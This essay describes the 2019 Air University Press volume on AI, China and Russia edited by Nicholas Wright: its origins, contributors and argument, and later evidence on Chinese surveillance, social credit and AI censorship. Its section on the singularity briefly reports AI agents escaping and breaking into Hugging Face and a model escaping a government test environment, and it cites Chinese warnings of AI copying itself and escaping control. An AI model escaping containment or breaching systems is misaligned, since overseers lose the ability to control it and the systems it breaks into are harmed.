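# Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order (2019), edited by Nicholas D. Wright

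## How the book was made, who wrote it and how it was used

*Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* is a collection of 27 chapters published in October 2019 by Air University Press, the publishing arm of the US Air Force's university in Alabama. Its editor, Nicholas D. Wright, wrote the first four chapters, and 24 other people wrote the rest. The central claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) gives large, industrially advanced states a plausible way to make their citizens rich while keeping tight political control over them, and that such states will compete with liberal democracies for influence over other countries. China is the main case and Russia the second. The book is chiefly for American policy makers and military planners, but according to its disclaimer, the opinions are the contributors' own and do not necessarily represent the policy of the Air Force,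 the Defense Department or any other US government agency.

### From an article to a Pentagon white paper

The book began as a publication of the Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a program of the US Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. NSI, the company that hosts much of the program's output, says on its web page *Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA) Program* that SMA dates from 2000 and helps military commands, the armed services and other government departments with "hard problem" planning. In practice, SMA brings academic research to people who plan operations. Astorino-Courtois writes in *Strategic Multi-layer Assessment (SMA) Report Card* that a typical project needs several agencies and disciplines and falls outside the core competence of any single service. J-39, an office in the Joint Staff's operations directorate, accepts and coordinates the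 projects. Past subjects include deterrence, influence operations, violent extremism and fragile states. The program is still active, and NSI dates the second phase of an SMA project on the military's cyber workforce to July 2026.

Wright has an unusual background for the editor of a book on world politics. He holds a medical degree and a doctorate in neuroscience from University College London (UCL), practiced as a neurologist, and used brain imaging to study how people make decisions before he moved into nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. By 2019 he was a consultant at the firm Intelligent Biology and held posts at Georgetown University, UCL and the think tank New America. He draws on his medical background in chapter 3, where he compares predicting dissent from personal data to detecting disease in people who have no symptoms yet.

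Wright set out the argument before SMA published it, in a summer 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article titled "How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order". By August, Goujon (2018) was citing the article for its reading of China's 2017 AI plan, in which the ability to predict "group cognition" opens new possibilities for shaping society. That autumn Wright gave a talk with the same title in SMA's speaker series. According to the summary in NSI's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018), which is dated both 1 October and 1 November, he opened with the claim that later opened the white paper, that AI offers states a new way to let citizens grow rich and still control them.

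A note in chapter 2 says that it draws in part on "Wright, 2018". The reference list entry under that name is "AI & Global Governance: Three Distinct AI Challenges for the UN", which United Nations University published on 7 December 2018. Like that piece, chapter 2 sorts AI's effects on the world into three groups. The note does not refer to the *Foreign Affairs* article, which, like the talk, is better understood as an earlier statement of the thesis that runs through all four of Wright's chapters.

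The white paper followed within weeks. *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2018) is dated December 2018, and Wright consulted web pages in its reference lists as late as 23 December, so he must have finished it in the last days of the month. The EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Contributes to White Paper on AI in China* (2019) identifies the Defense Department as the sponsor. In the book Wright thanks Hriar Cabayan, the director of SMA, for helping to shape the work, and Mariah Yager, the "integration editor", who worked for both SMA and NSI. Neither he nor anyone else explains in the front matter how SMA came to commission the study, who first asked for it, whether a particular command wanted it, or how SMA and Wright picked the contributors. The cover carries the label "periodic publication", which suggests a standing series more than an answer to one commander's question, though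 that is an inference from the label.

### What changed between the white paper and the book

Little changed between the two versions, which have the same 24 contributors and the same 27 chapters in the same order. The "opening remarks" became prefaces, the executive summary became an introduction, and the references moved from the ends of chapters to the back of the volume. Chapter 2 carries over almost word for word.

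The clearest revisions are in two of the military chapters. Lora Saalman's chapter 21, on Chinese research into hypersonic glide vehicles (maneuverable weapons that fly at more than five times the speed of sound), originally had the neutral title "China's Integration of Neural Networks into Hypersonic Glide Vehicles". The book's title for it, "China's Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Offense", states her most contentious conclusion. She also cut a remark that China's official military strategy of 2015 was a poor guide to the country's direction. Samuel Bendett's chapter 22, on Russia, gained material from 2019: a March agreement between Hyundai and the Russian search company Yandex on driverless cars, a government meeting on AI that Vladimir Putin chaired on 30 May, and a draft national AI strategy that Bendett had written about in September, a month before publication.

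The book was produced hastily. Bendett's additions still contain the drafting note "With a new source" in three places, and a passage near the start of chapter 2 appears twice. The library data on the copyright page gives the title but has "TBD" for names, subjects and classification. The title page lists one contributor, Robert Morgus, as "Roger". These errors don't affect the argument, but they are relevant to dating the evidence. Outside Bendett's chapter, the research is often about a year older than October 2019.

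### The six parts and their authors

Wright's four chapters supply the framework, and the others fill in, test or dispute parts of it.

| Part | Chapters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| I. AI, domestic political regimes, and the global order | 1–4 | Wright's framework, from the technology to rivalry between political systems |
| II. Chinese and Russian models | 5–8 | How each state uses digital tools to govern and control at home |
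| III. Export and emulation | 9–13 | Whether and how those models spread, and who gains |
| IV. China's foreign policy | 14–17 | How tighter control at home might alter conduct abroad |
| V. Military dimensions | 18–22 | Hacking, escalation, command decisions and weapons |
| VI. Artistic perspectives and the humanities | 23–27 | Fiction and essays on possible futures |

China specialists are the largest group of contributors. They include Shazeda Ahmed of Berkeley, who did fieldwork on local credit schemes; Rogier Creemers of Leiden, who studies Chinese technology policy and law; Jeffrey Ding of Oxford, whose newsletter translates Chinese writing on AI; Samantha Hoffman, who works on Chinese state security; and Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military. Saalman earned her doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Three political scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology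 (MIT), Benjamin Chang, Kacie Miura and Rachel Esplin Odell, wrote most of Part IV. The three Russia specialists are Bendett, Morgus and Jaclyn Kerr of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

Other contributors worked on cyber conflict and military technology. Martin Libicki taught at the US Naval Academy and Chris Demchak at the Naval War College. Herbert Lin, a physicist by training, worked on cyber policy at Stanford. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former diplomat, had served as rapporteur for three United Nations expert groups on information security. Valentin Weber studied information controls at Oxford, and Laura Steckman, a social scientist at the research organization MITRE, had worked with the Marine Corps on information operations.

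At least six of the 24 contributors were still working toward doctorates, several of them on the questions they wrote about, so the chapters are closer to current research and less settled than is usual in an official publication. No contributor lists an affiliation with a Chinese or Russian institution. The book therefore describes the aims of the Chinese and Russian governments only from outside, though several contributors read the languages and had lived or studied in the countries.

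Six people wrote Part VI: a United Nations University researcher, a research assistant, a national security lecturer, a defense university scholar, a professional forecaster, and Lieutenant Colonel Jennifer Snow of US Special Operations Command, the only serving officer among the book's 24 contributors. Snow's short story "The Parade Cleaners" follows Chad, who monitors a shopping street where every passer-by carries a visible, color-coded social score. During a festival, drones hand out promotions to the crowd. That night he finds hundreds of the newly promoted dead in the street, and the authorities report 257,000 people "cleaned" to free up resources. Lydia Kostopoulos wrote two fictional government memoranda, dated 2024 and 2029. The first sets up a new branch of intelligence gathering inside virtual reality, and the second deals with the risk that an adversary could extract state secrets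 through a device that links a brain to a computer. Kostopoulos explains that she wanted readers to picture the future in a way that technical reports do not allow, and Wright calls the artists' pieces "illuminating sidelights". They are illuminating, but they are not evidence. The scoring system Snow imagines works far more smoothly than the local schemes Ahmed studied, which still faced large technical and administrative obstacles.

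### A general and a historian

The two prefaces differ somewhat. Alexus Grynkewich, an Air Force general who was at J-39 when the white paper came out, wrote the American one. He thinks the effect of AI on countries' domestic political systems had received little close study, and he expects competition among the digital versions of democracy, authoritarianism and the hybrid between them to be a defining feature of the century. He concludes, "We must not be caught by surprise," but the rest of his preface is more cautious. He writes that AI favored surveillance but still needed much human labor and large, well-prepared stores of data, and that a more authoritarian China would not necessarily be more expansionist. He also warns of a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety frighten another into responding in kind. As China governs more through vast digital systems,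 he argues, those systems become more tempting targets and its leaders feel less secure. He therefore thinks the United States should compete for influence among allies and swing states, countries that might move toward any of the rival models, while taking care not to escalate.

Lawrence Freedman, the historian of strategy at King's College London, begins the British preface with the prediction defense thinkers made in the 1990s that better sensors, digital communications and precision weapons would bring about a revolution in military affairs. They expected too much of the new weapons, because political and social forces drove the wars that followed, and opponents used ambushes and terrorism to make the weapons less effective. They also underestimated how widely the technology would spread. Smartphones later gave ordinary people tools that only specialists had once had, and moved conflict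 into everyday life and public opinion.

Freedman then argues that the Cold War ended because the Soviet system failed its own people and lost legitimacy through repression. The West led that contest of ideas throughout. He expects the next one to be harder, since China has invested heavily in the technology of social control while unpopular wars and financial crises have made liberal democracy somewhat less appealing. But he also notes that China, unlike the Soviet Union, depends on trade with the rest of the world, and he thinks it unwise to forecast by extending trends. He thinks the technology's likely path may be far easier to foresee than how it will interact with a changing political setting. This qualifies Wright's project, which reasons from the technical strengths of AI to the shape of world politics.

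### Circulation, citation and influence

SMA promoted the white paper with two panels in early 2019, both moderated by Wright. The first, on 12 February, covered events inside China and Russia and their effects abroad. NSI's notice, *AI, China, Russia and the Global Order* (2019), lists Ahmed, Bendett, Creemers, Odell, Morgus and Weber as speakers. According to NSI's summary, Weber described China's model of information control and discussed what the United States could do to keep other countries from adopting it. The second panel, on 7 March, added relative power and military questions, and NSI lists Hoffman, Kania, Kerr, Lewis, Libicki, Lin and Saalman as speakers. According to NSI, Lewis gave the sceptic's case against China's "unstoppable" rise, so the SMA audience heard dissent as well as the thesis. Thirteen of the 24 contributors spoke at the two panels, but none of the six who wrote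 Part VI were among them.

The text was free from the start. Wright's white paper appeared on the website of Andrew Erickson, a scholar of the Chinese military, on 21 January 2019, and the EastWest Institute publicized Saalman's chapter the next day. MIT's security studies program lists the contribution by Esplin Odell (2018) among its publications. The book made the text more widely available. Air University Press cleared it for unlimited distribution and used it to relaunch the Fairchild Series, a line of studies named after the university's first commander that had lapsed for several years. In a notice of 8 October 2019, the publisher offers the book to read online and recommends it as a "comprehensive primer" on how new technologies will affect the West's near-peer competitors. Texas A&M University holds the book as an electronic government document, and its cataloguers note that the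 page numbers jump from 217 to 237. In an undated post on APAN, an information-sharing network of the US military, the writer calls the book "a fascinating look" at AI as an issue between near-peer powers.

This distribution shows that officers, students and researchers could easily find the book, and that the Air Force's university thought it suitable for teaching. Goujon cited Wright's magazine article four months before the white paper existed, so her citation shows the reach of his idea rather than that of the book. The notices and catalogue entries don't show how reviewers received the book or how much later military, congressional or scholarly work relied on it.

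No policy decision can be traced to the book on this evidence. The closest sign of official attention is Grynkewich's preface, and he came from the office that ran the program. Wright advises the United States to keep its own democracy robust, to exert influence in swing states and international institutions, and to push back against the digital authoritarian and hybrid "heartlands" without setting off a spiral of fear. He attaches no budget, law or program to these recommendations, which makes their influence harder to trace. Many later American policies toward China would fit them whether or not the officials responsible had read the book. Only a planning document, a hearing record or an official's own account that names the book could show that it had influenced a policy.

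## Wright's argument, from machine perception to rival political systems

Wright's four chapters build the book's central claim in steps, each depending on the one before. AI became good at perceiving faces, speech and patterns in data, which makes it useful for surveillance and censorship. A state that combines surveillance with its official records might control people cheaply enough to let the economy grow, and other governments may then buy or copy its system. Wright has fairly firm evidence for the early steps, but relies increasingly on calling the later ones plausible.

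### What AI could do, and what it still can't

Wright uses "AI" to mean a group of technologies: AI proper, machine learning (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules), very large datasets, and devices that sense and act. He dates the leap in AI to about 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million labeled images and roughly halved the best previous error rate at recognizing objects. By 2015 a program was learning to play Atari games from little more than the pixels and the score. In 2016 AlphaGo beat a world-class human player at Go after learning from about 100 million games. Wright attributes this progress to faster computers, bigger datasets and several moderate improvements to the algorithms.

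Wright finds that AI has become good at perception and at choosing actions in closed tasks that are well described by large amounts of data, such as playing a board game or cooling a data center. Politics is not a closed task, so his argument depends almost entirely on perception. For example, a cheap camera in an office lobby can now identify the people who walk past it.

AI programs also had two big limits. They needed huge amounts of data, often labeled by hand, and generalized poorly from one setting to another. They also lacked common sense about context. Wright's example is a picture of a baby holding something that might be a toothbrush or a gun. He concluded that any surveillance system would need many human workers for the foreseeable future, and that a state building one would spend its first years running pilot projects and preparing its databases.

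Language models have since removed much of the first limit. They learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which nobody has to label, and they can often pick up a new task from a few examples. They also handle context far better, and a current model that reads images would rarely mistake the toothbrush for a gun. A censor in 2026 therefore needs fewer people to read posts than Wright assumed, so his argument that AI aids surveillance is stronger now than when he made it. But predicting whether a particular schoolteacher will join a protest still requires someone to supply records of who did what, however much text the model has learned from.

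The reason for keeping people in charge has also shifted. Wright wanted teams of humans and machines because the machines understood too little, whereas Chinese regulators now worry that AI systems will do too much. In May 2026 China's cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks largely on their own. The guidelines give users the final say over an agent's decisions and require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

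### One citizen's data

Wright borrows the term "ground truth" for reliable records such as tax returns, medical files and criminal records. These records serve as the correct answers when a program is trained on phone and camera data, as the labels did for the 1.2 million images. Governments usually hold the records or decide who may see them, so a company with millions of users may still lack the records it needs to make its data useful. Wright thinks a state that monitors Xinjiang closely, online and in person, can therefore use the detailed results to train programs for use elsewhere.

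A hypothetical schoolteacher in a large Chinese city carries a phone that records where she goes, what she buys and how long she looks at parts of the screen. Cameras at the school gate and in the metro recognize her face. Each record costs little to collect and reveals little on its own. The state also holds her tax and medical records, along with the tax, medical and police records of millions of other people. Engineers start with people whose outcomes the state already knows, such as those police have detained for protesting, and train a program to find what their phone and camera data had in common beforehand. They then run the program on the teacher, who has no police record, and get a score for how closely she resembles those people. Wright's closest real example is a Chinese lender, Smart Finance, which reportedly used details like typing speed and battery level to predict whether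 borrowers would repay.

Officials can use the score to hide her posts on a forbidden subject while leaving her lesson plans and online shopping alone, so that censorship does little harm to business. They can also send police to see her and skip most of her neighbors. They may not have to do anything, because she knows the system exists and censors herself. Wright thinks self-censorship was perhaps the most important tool of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. He also argues that behavior shapes belief. People required by law to wear seat belts came to approve of them, and people who must act like responsible citizens all day may likewise come to believe in acting that way.

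The seat-belt comparison is weak. A seat belt protects the person who wears it, and few drivers had deep convictions against wearing one. People under dictatorships have often conformed in public for years without changing their opinions. Self-censorship can also undermine prediction, though Wright treats the two as reinforcing each other. The more carefully the teacher and people like her behave because they know about the system, the less their data distinguishes loyal people from cautious ones.

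### Why rare dissent produces false alarms

Wright compares predicting dissent to medicine but gives no error rates, which matter a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose, in an example not from the book, that a city of 1,000,000 people has 1,000 dissenters and that a test is 95% accurate for both dissenters and everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenters | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
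| Others | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

The test catches nearly all the dissenters, but only 950 of the 50,900 people it flags are dissenters, or about 1.9%. For even half of the flags to be right, the test would have to clear about 99.9% of the people who aren't dissenters. Doctors have the same problem and settle doubtful cases with a second, better test, such as a biopsy, but a government has no comparable way to confirm that someone will take part in a protest that hasn't happened yet.

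This doesn't refute the argument. If an official spent an hour on each of the 50,900 files, the work would occupy about 25 people for a year, which a large state can easily afford. A state that only wants to slow down some posts, or to decide whom to watch more closely, can use a crude list. But arresting 50,000 people to find 950 would be expensive and would turn people against the government who had not opposed it before. It would also weaken self-censorship, since people who expect punishment however they behave have less reason to behave. A list this inaccurate is therefore better suited to mild, broad pressure than to the precise control that Wright calls "selective" and "predictive".

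### The promise of wealth

Wright thinks inexpensive control matters because, for decades, no sizeable industrial country had made its people rich, measured by income per head, without some accommodation with liberal democracy. He treats Singapore as an exception because it is a tiny city-state that had an extraordinary first leader. China had grown remarkably, but it was unclear how it could move beyond middle income without opening further. Wright argues that AI might break the historical pattern because it would let a government allow information to flow for business while blocking it for politics, and spend less on policing.

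Wright gives little evidence that digital control saves money. He cites one large figure, at least $196 billion of Chinese spending on internal security in a single year, to show that China can afford such a system. He adds that the budget was growing fast and that big-data platforms probably explained much of the growth. At least while the system was being built, China appears to have paid for digital control in addition to its older methods.

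AI might also improve central planning, the weak point of the Soviet economy. Wright cites Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who argued that planners with enough information could better predict and direct market forces. Wright makes the more modest claim that AI would add to market signals and shift the balance somewhat toward the state. The classic objection to planning is that much of what planners need to know shows up only when people spend their own money, and that officials send false reports upward. More data helps with the first problem in some industries, but censorship makes the second worse, because the posts a local government most wants to hide are often the ones from which the capital could learn what is going wrong.

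Wright concludes that AI gives rulers the story they need about where they are heading, which is a narrower claim than a forecast of growth. He takes this idea from Freedman, who has described strategy as moving to a next stage that leaders can realistically reach, with some sense of the destination. Building a database is such a stage. Even if China failed to grow beyond middle income, it would by then own perhaps the most formidable system of control ever built. Wright is persuasive that a story can guide policy without being true, but he offers hardly any economics to show whether such a state would grow rich.

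### Three kinds of regime and a third reverse wave

Wright defines a domestic political regime as a country's government and state institutions and how these interact with society. He sorts regimes into three types. A liberal democracy combines competitive elections and universal suffrage with checks that protect citizens from the state. An authoritarian regime rules from above whether or not people consent, though it may tolerate considerable economic or religious freedom. A hybrid regime mixes the two, for example by holding contested elections that the government tilts in its own favor. Wright notes that hybrid regimes often last and are not just transitional.

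Any of the three becomes "digital" when it depends on digital technology to function. Much of the equipment is the same everywhere. The three differ in their privacy laws, in how far the police may watch ordinary people, and above all in whether anyone may combine company data with government records.

Wright draws on the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who in 1991 described three waves of democratization. In Wright's table, the first wave produced about 29 democracies by 1926, and a reverse wave cut the number to 12 by 1942. The second peaked at 36 in 1962 and fell back to 30. The third began in 1974 and stopped around 2006, and Wright believes the world is now in a third reverse wave. Fascism appeared in the first reversal. "Bureaucratic authoritarianism" appeared in the second, mainly in Latin America, where armed forces governed as institutions and meant to stay in power. He expects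 digital authoritarianism to be the new form this time, and notes that Huntington had mentioned a possible "electronic dictatorship". Two earlier cases are weak evidence that each reversal brings a new form of authoritarianism, but the current reversal is real.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies held 74% of the world's people, up from 50% in 2005, and 44 countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005. The report also cites research that finds the present wave of autocratization longer, wider and deeper than that of the 1930s. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using its own scores for political rights and civil liberties.

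| Wright's type | Wright's case | Category in Nord and colleagues, 2025 | Freedom House score for 2025, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | United States | Electoral democracy | 81 |
| Hybrid | Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12 |
| Authoritarian | China | Closed autocracy | 9 |

Russia is now much more like China than the label "hybrid" suggests, although the two governments still manage public opinion differently. Wright had already seen the country moving toward one-party dictatorship under Putin.

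These figures confirm the reverse wave but give much less support to the claim that AI gives it its form. Nord and colleagues trace the trend back at least 25 years, to well before the 2012 leap. The most common tactic they find is media censorship, in 32 of the 44 countries, followed by repression of civil society, in 30. Political torture is getting worse in 33 countries worldwide. Freedom House blames coups, wars, attacks on institutions by elected leaders and harsher repression by existing autocrats. Governments can do all of this without machine learning, and many have done so in the past.

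### Guarded optimism

Wright was cautiously hopeful about established democracies. Countries with strong traditions of liberty would probably use the technology in keeping with them, as the United States had when Americans pushed back against a Pentagon data-gathering program in the early 2000s and the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. Earlier governments had broken up trusts and restrained Microsoft, so later ones could deal with Facebook. Checks and balances would stop officials from freely combining tax, medical and police records with data from people's devices. The example of a working digital dictatorship might even help, by leading people to see dull questions of data policy as a choice about what kind of country they wanted.

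The record of democracies since then supports him fairly well. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout the next two decades. The United States supports him less clearly. Freedom House still rates it Free, but its score fell by 3 points in 2025, to the lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002. It has lost 12 points over twenty years, under presidents of both parties. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years, though they place it near the boundary. They find its elections stable so far, but their measure of Congress's restraint on the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest point in more than a century.

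This matters for Wright's argument because he relied on those checks to keep the databases separate. Neither index measures whether officials have joined the databases, but the checks are weaker than he assumed, and so far the Chinese example has not prompted the recovery he thought it might.

### Swing states and advice to Washington

In the last step of his argument, Wright divides the world into three heartlands, the United States, China and Russia, and the swing states around them. China and Russia supply equipment and advice, and he lists reported Chinese sales and support in countries from Malaysia to Ethiopia. Demand comes from governments that want development without losing control. Their citizens may disagree, yet still buy the smartphones on which the system would run. This makes the system cheaper to set up. The Stasi and the KGB needed expensive machinery, and North Korea needed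 a vast network of informers, but much of the new apparatus consists of phones people already carry. Existing institutions can also help, so a former Soviet republic with a successor to the KGB could adopt Russian methods fairly easily.

A country can buy Chinese surveillance technology without copying China's political system. A mayor who uses facial recognition to catch thieves can still be voted out. Wright's first chapter gives another reason to doubt that these exports will spread the Chinese model, though he does not take it up in the fourth. If ground truth data makes the other data useful, a country with incomplete tax rolls and paper medical files could import every device China sells and still be unable to predict much about its citizens. The poorer swing states would be able to watch people but not forecast much of their behavior. That may be enough for a government that only wants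 to find its critics, but it falls short of the model that was supposed to make a country rich. Wright also grants that military power, trade, old grievances and luck will influence governments' choices.

Wright advises the United States to keep its democracy robust at home, exert influence in the swing states, and push back against the rival heartlands. At home he fears capture by a few technology companies, a drift into mass surveillance, and the rise of a military-industrial complex in the name of resisting China. A digital democracy that avoided all this would attract others by example, and Washington could add diplomatic, economic, informational and commercial means in the swing states. The rest of the advice depends on the first part, because the example will attract others only while American democracy works. By the measures above, this is also the part in most trouble. Pushing back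 is the vaguest part, since Wright does not explain how Beijing could distinguish it from the hostility he wants to avoid.

### Why the singularity came last

Rivalry between regimes is one of three "bundles" into which Wright sorts AI's challenges to the global order, and he thinks failure in any of them would be catastrophic. The second is an "nth industrial revolution" in transport, medicine, war and much else. He expects it to resemble earlier upheavals. Uber drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving cars would be much like shop workers who lost theirs to Amazon, and governments would need to provide welfare and retraining. The third is the singularity, the point at which accelerating progress produces an AI that exceeds human intelligence and escapes human control. It might destroy humanity or bring plenty. Wright also puts in this bundle Henry Kissinger's fear that people would lose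 their understanding of themselves, but he dismisses it because people coped with Darwin's ideas.

Wright wrote that the singularity might come this century and was the biggest single concern for many AI scientists. He put it last because nobody knew when, how or whether it would happen, which left little to plan, while other problems would arrive "a lot sooner". He also doubted that anyone could persuade American, Chinese or Russian leaders to stop programs they thought vital to security. This was a reasonable way to divide up work in 2018, and the first bundle had received the least study. But not knowing the date is a poor reason to wait. Governments built controls on nuclear weapons, which Wright himself used as a comparison, without knowing when or whether a war would come.

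The third bundle now appears in official documents. The Straits Times reports that a safety framework issued under China's cyberspace regulator in September 2024 said future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". There were also small, concrete cases that summer. OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment in August.

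The starkest Chinese statement appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, the China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The passage was not a slip, because the journal's website repeated it on 27 November in a shorter piece, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global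 AI Governance Face?").

It is still one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan gives far more space to forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries, and does not call for slower development. Qing Yuan also defends each state's right to choose how it governs AI, which belongs to Wright's first bundle. Two months earlier, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering" and had a more immediate fear, that people would use AI to tear society apart. A government with that fear would find it hard to separate keeping control of AI from keeping control of the country, which makes Wright's division between the bundles less clear.

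On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs notes that China's short record adds little detail. Guardrails are much less restrictive than the halt that Wright thought no leader would accept.

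## Chinese and Russian digital control, and how far it spread

Wright treats China and Russia as two kinds of regime that other governments might copy. The country specialists in Parts II and III look more closely at how digital control works, and several describe systems that are older, patchier and less dependent on AI than his framework suggests.

### Automating a Leninist method

Samantha Hoffman starts with "social management", the Chinese Communist Party's term for how its leaders manage both the Party itself and its dealings with society. It follows the Leninist idea of a small, trained vanguard leading everyone else. Under Mao's "mass line", the Party collects people's scattered ideas, works them into a system and teaches that system back to them until they accept it as their own. Party theorists wanted automation decades before they had the computers for it. In 1957 Qian Xuesen,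 the father of Chinese rocketry, urged Chinese scholars to adopt this kind of management to solve social problems. According to a 1984 report, a few individuals could no longer manage society effectively without data, systems analysis and decision models.

Grid policing followed in 2001 and 2002, when cities such as Shanghai began dividing their streets into small areas, each with a manager who collects information and tries to settle trouble early. Police add to this information with photographs and videos they take at protests. Another project, the Golden Shield, linked the Ministry of Public Security to its local bureaus. Once travelers had to register under their real names, police could match hotel check-ins to their files. Hoffman sees the social credit system as another layer of control. The technology that lets people pay by phone also gives the government records, so people take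 part for convenience as well as out of fear.

Hoffman names two obstacles that better software does not remove. The first is that security services strong enough to protect the leaders can also be turned against them, as seems to have happened under Zhou Yongkang, the security chief who expanded the grid. The second is that the agencies cooperate badly. She works mostly from Party documents and official media, which are good evidence of what leaders wanted but weaker evidence of what local officials built.

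### What a low score costs

Shazeda Ahmed describes China's social credit system as a national effort to better enforce existing laws through blacklists, data sharing and rewards for "trustworthy" conduct. In a "credit city", the local government and a technology company pool their data to judge residents and businesses. Suzhou, a city of 10.6 million, designed its scheme with Ant Financial, a payments company that grew out of Alibaba. Residents start at 100 points and can reach 200 by giving blood, volunteering or winning awards. Appearing on a state blacklist lowers the score, but Ahmed could find no penalty for a low score other than missing the perks of a high one. In Fuzhou, the perks included renting an umbrella without a deposit.

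The projects she reviewed made little or no use of AI. Fuzhou's partner, JD Finance, advertised AI but did not make clear whether the AI scored residents or only recognized their faces. Government departments kept their records on separate "information islands", and a new cybersecurity law made some of them less willing to share because they feared punishment if data leaked. At a summit on credit cities, 81% of the mayors surveyed thought full implementation would take about ten more years.

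These findings contradict other parts of the book. Freedman writes in his preface that China is using AI to reward or punish individuals for how well they behave, and Valentin Weber writes in chapter 9 that phone apps add citizens' everyday actions to a social credit system. Ahmed found no central score and no sign that cameras fed one. Her work also weakens Wright's argument about ground truth data, which depends on a state being able to combine its own records with companies' data. China should be the easiest place to do that, but its departments were struggling to share records with one another. But her evidence does not show that Chinese surveillance in general is weak, since the police in Xinjiang don't need a points scheme to watch people.

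Later reporting mostly supports her. A high score was supposed to earn longer loans at Suzhou's library, but staff there said few people asked about it, the Los Angeles Times' *China’s trial program to rate citizens on public behavior* (2019) reports. One resident called it a "vanity project". The city tried again in September 2020 with a "civility code" that gave everyone 1,000 points and tracked traffic behavior and volunteering, but withdrew it after online criticism, according to Global Voices' *A Chinese city withdraws ‘civility code’ following online criticism* (2020). Fuzhou's score is voluntary, according to Digital Asia Hub. *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, from the Stanford research center SCCEI, counts 19 cities out of about 330 that score behavior this way.

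China's most powerful blacklist, according to The Wire China (2023), is the Supreme People's Court's register of people who default on court judgments. The court bars people on the list from flying, buying property and sending their children to private schools. These penalties can ruin someone's life, but a clerk could manage the list with a database.

Beijing's recent plans are largely about business. Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to improve social credit system* (2025) reports 23 measures meant to build a unified national market. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes an April 2026 plan that sets up a framework for judging companies' credit, partly to help small firms borrow. The law firm CMS expects a single rating for companies eventually but says none exists yet. In mid-January 2026, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*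 still listed the national law as not enacted. Even the mayors' estimate of ten years, which runs out around 2027, now looks optimistic.

### Language models in censorship and the courts

AI has made much more difference to Chinese censorship. Weber cites a 2013 study of Weibo, a Chinese counterpart to Twitter, which found that a largely automated system deleted 30% of contentious posts within half an hour and 90% within a day. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that by 2025 AI was doing much of the censorship across the Chinese internet and could delete banned material within seconds. Chinese law holds companies responsible for what their users post, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built moderation systems for their own platforms, then sold them to smaller firms that needed to comply.

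In Baidu's version, a model estimates how likely a post is to break the rules. The system blocks the clear cases and sends borderline ones to a person, whose decision helps train the model. Ryan and colleagues looked at 100 job advertisements from 2025 for such reviewers. Most offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), and employers wanted "political acumen" and a feel for news. Some asked for Uyghur or Tibetan, languages that commercial models handle poorly. Wright was right that censorship would still need people. But job advertisements can't show how many posts each reviewer now covers, which we would need to know to work out how much cheaper censorship has become.

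Shanghai's "206 System" combines data from police, prosecutors and courts to advise on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous he is. Two academics with inside access found that it weighed more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. Shanghai's prosecutors also use language models to recommend sentences for defendants. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution has to submit a written explanation to superiors for approval. This is close to what Hoffman described, because the city's leaders can use the same system to control their own officials as well as suspects.

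A government that is willing to detain innocent people may act on a list of suspects even if the list is inaccurate. In Xinjiang, early versions of the region's policing platform wrongly marked some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow it without question.

Ryan and colleagues rely heavily on procurement notices, company claims and official announcements, which are better evidence of what authorities bought than of how well it works. They also describe the use of generative AI in city surveillance as early-stage.

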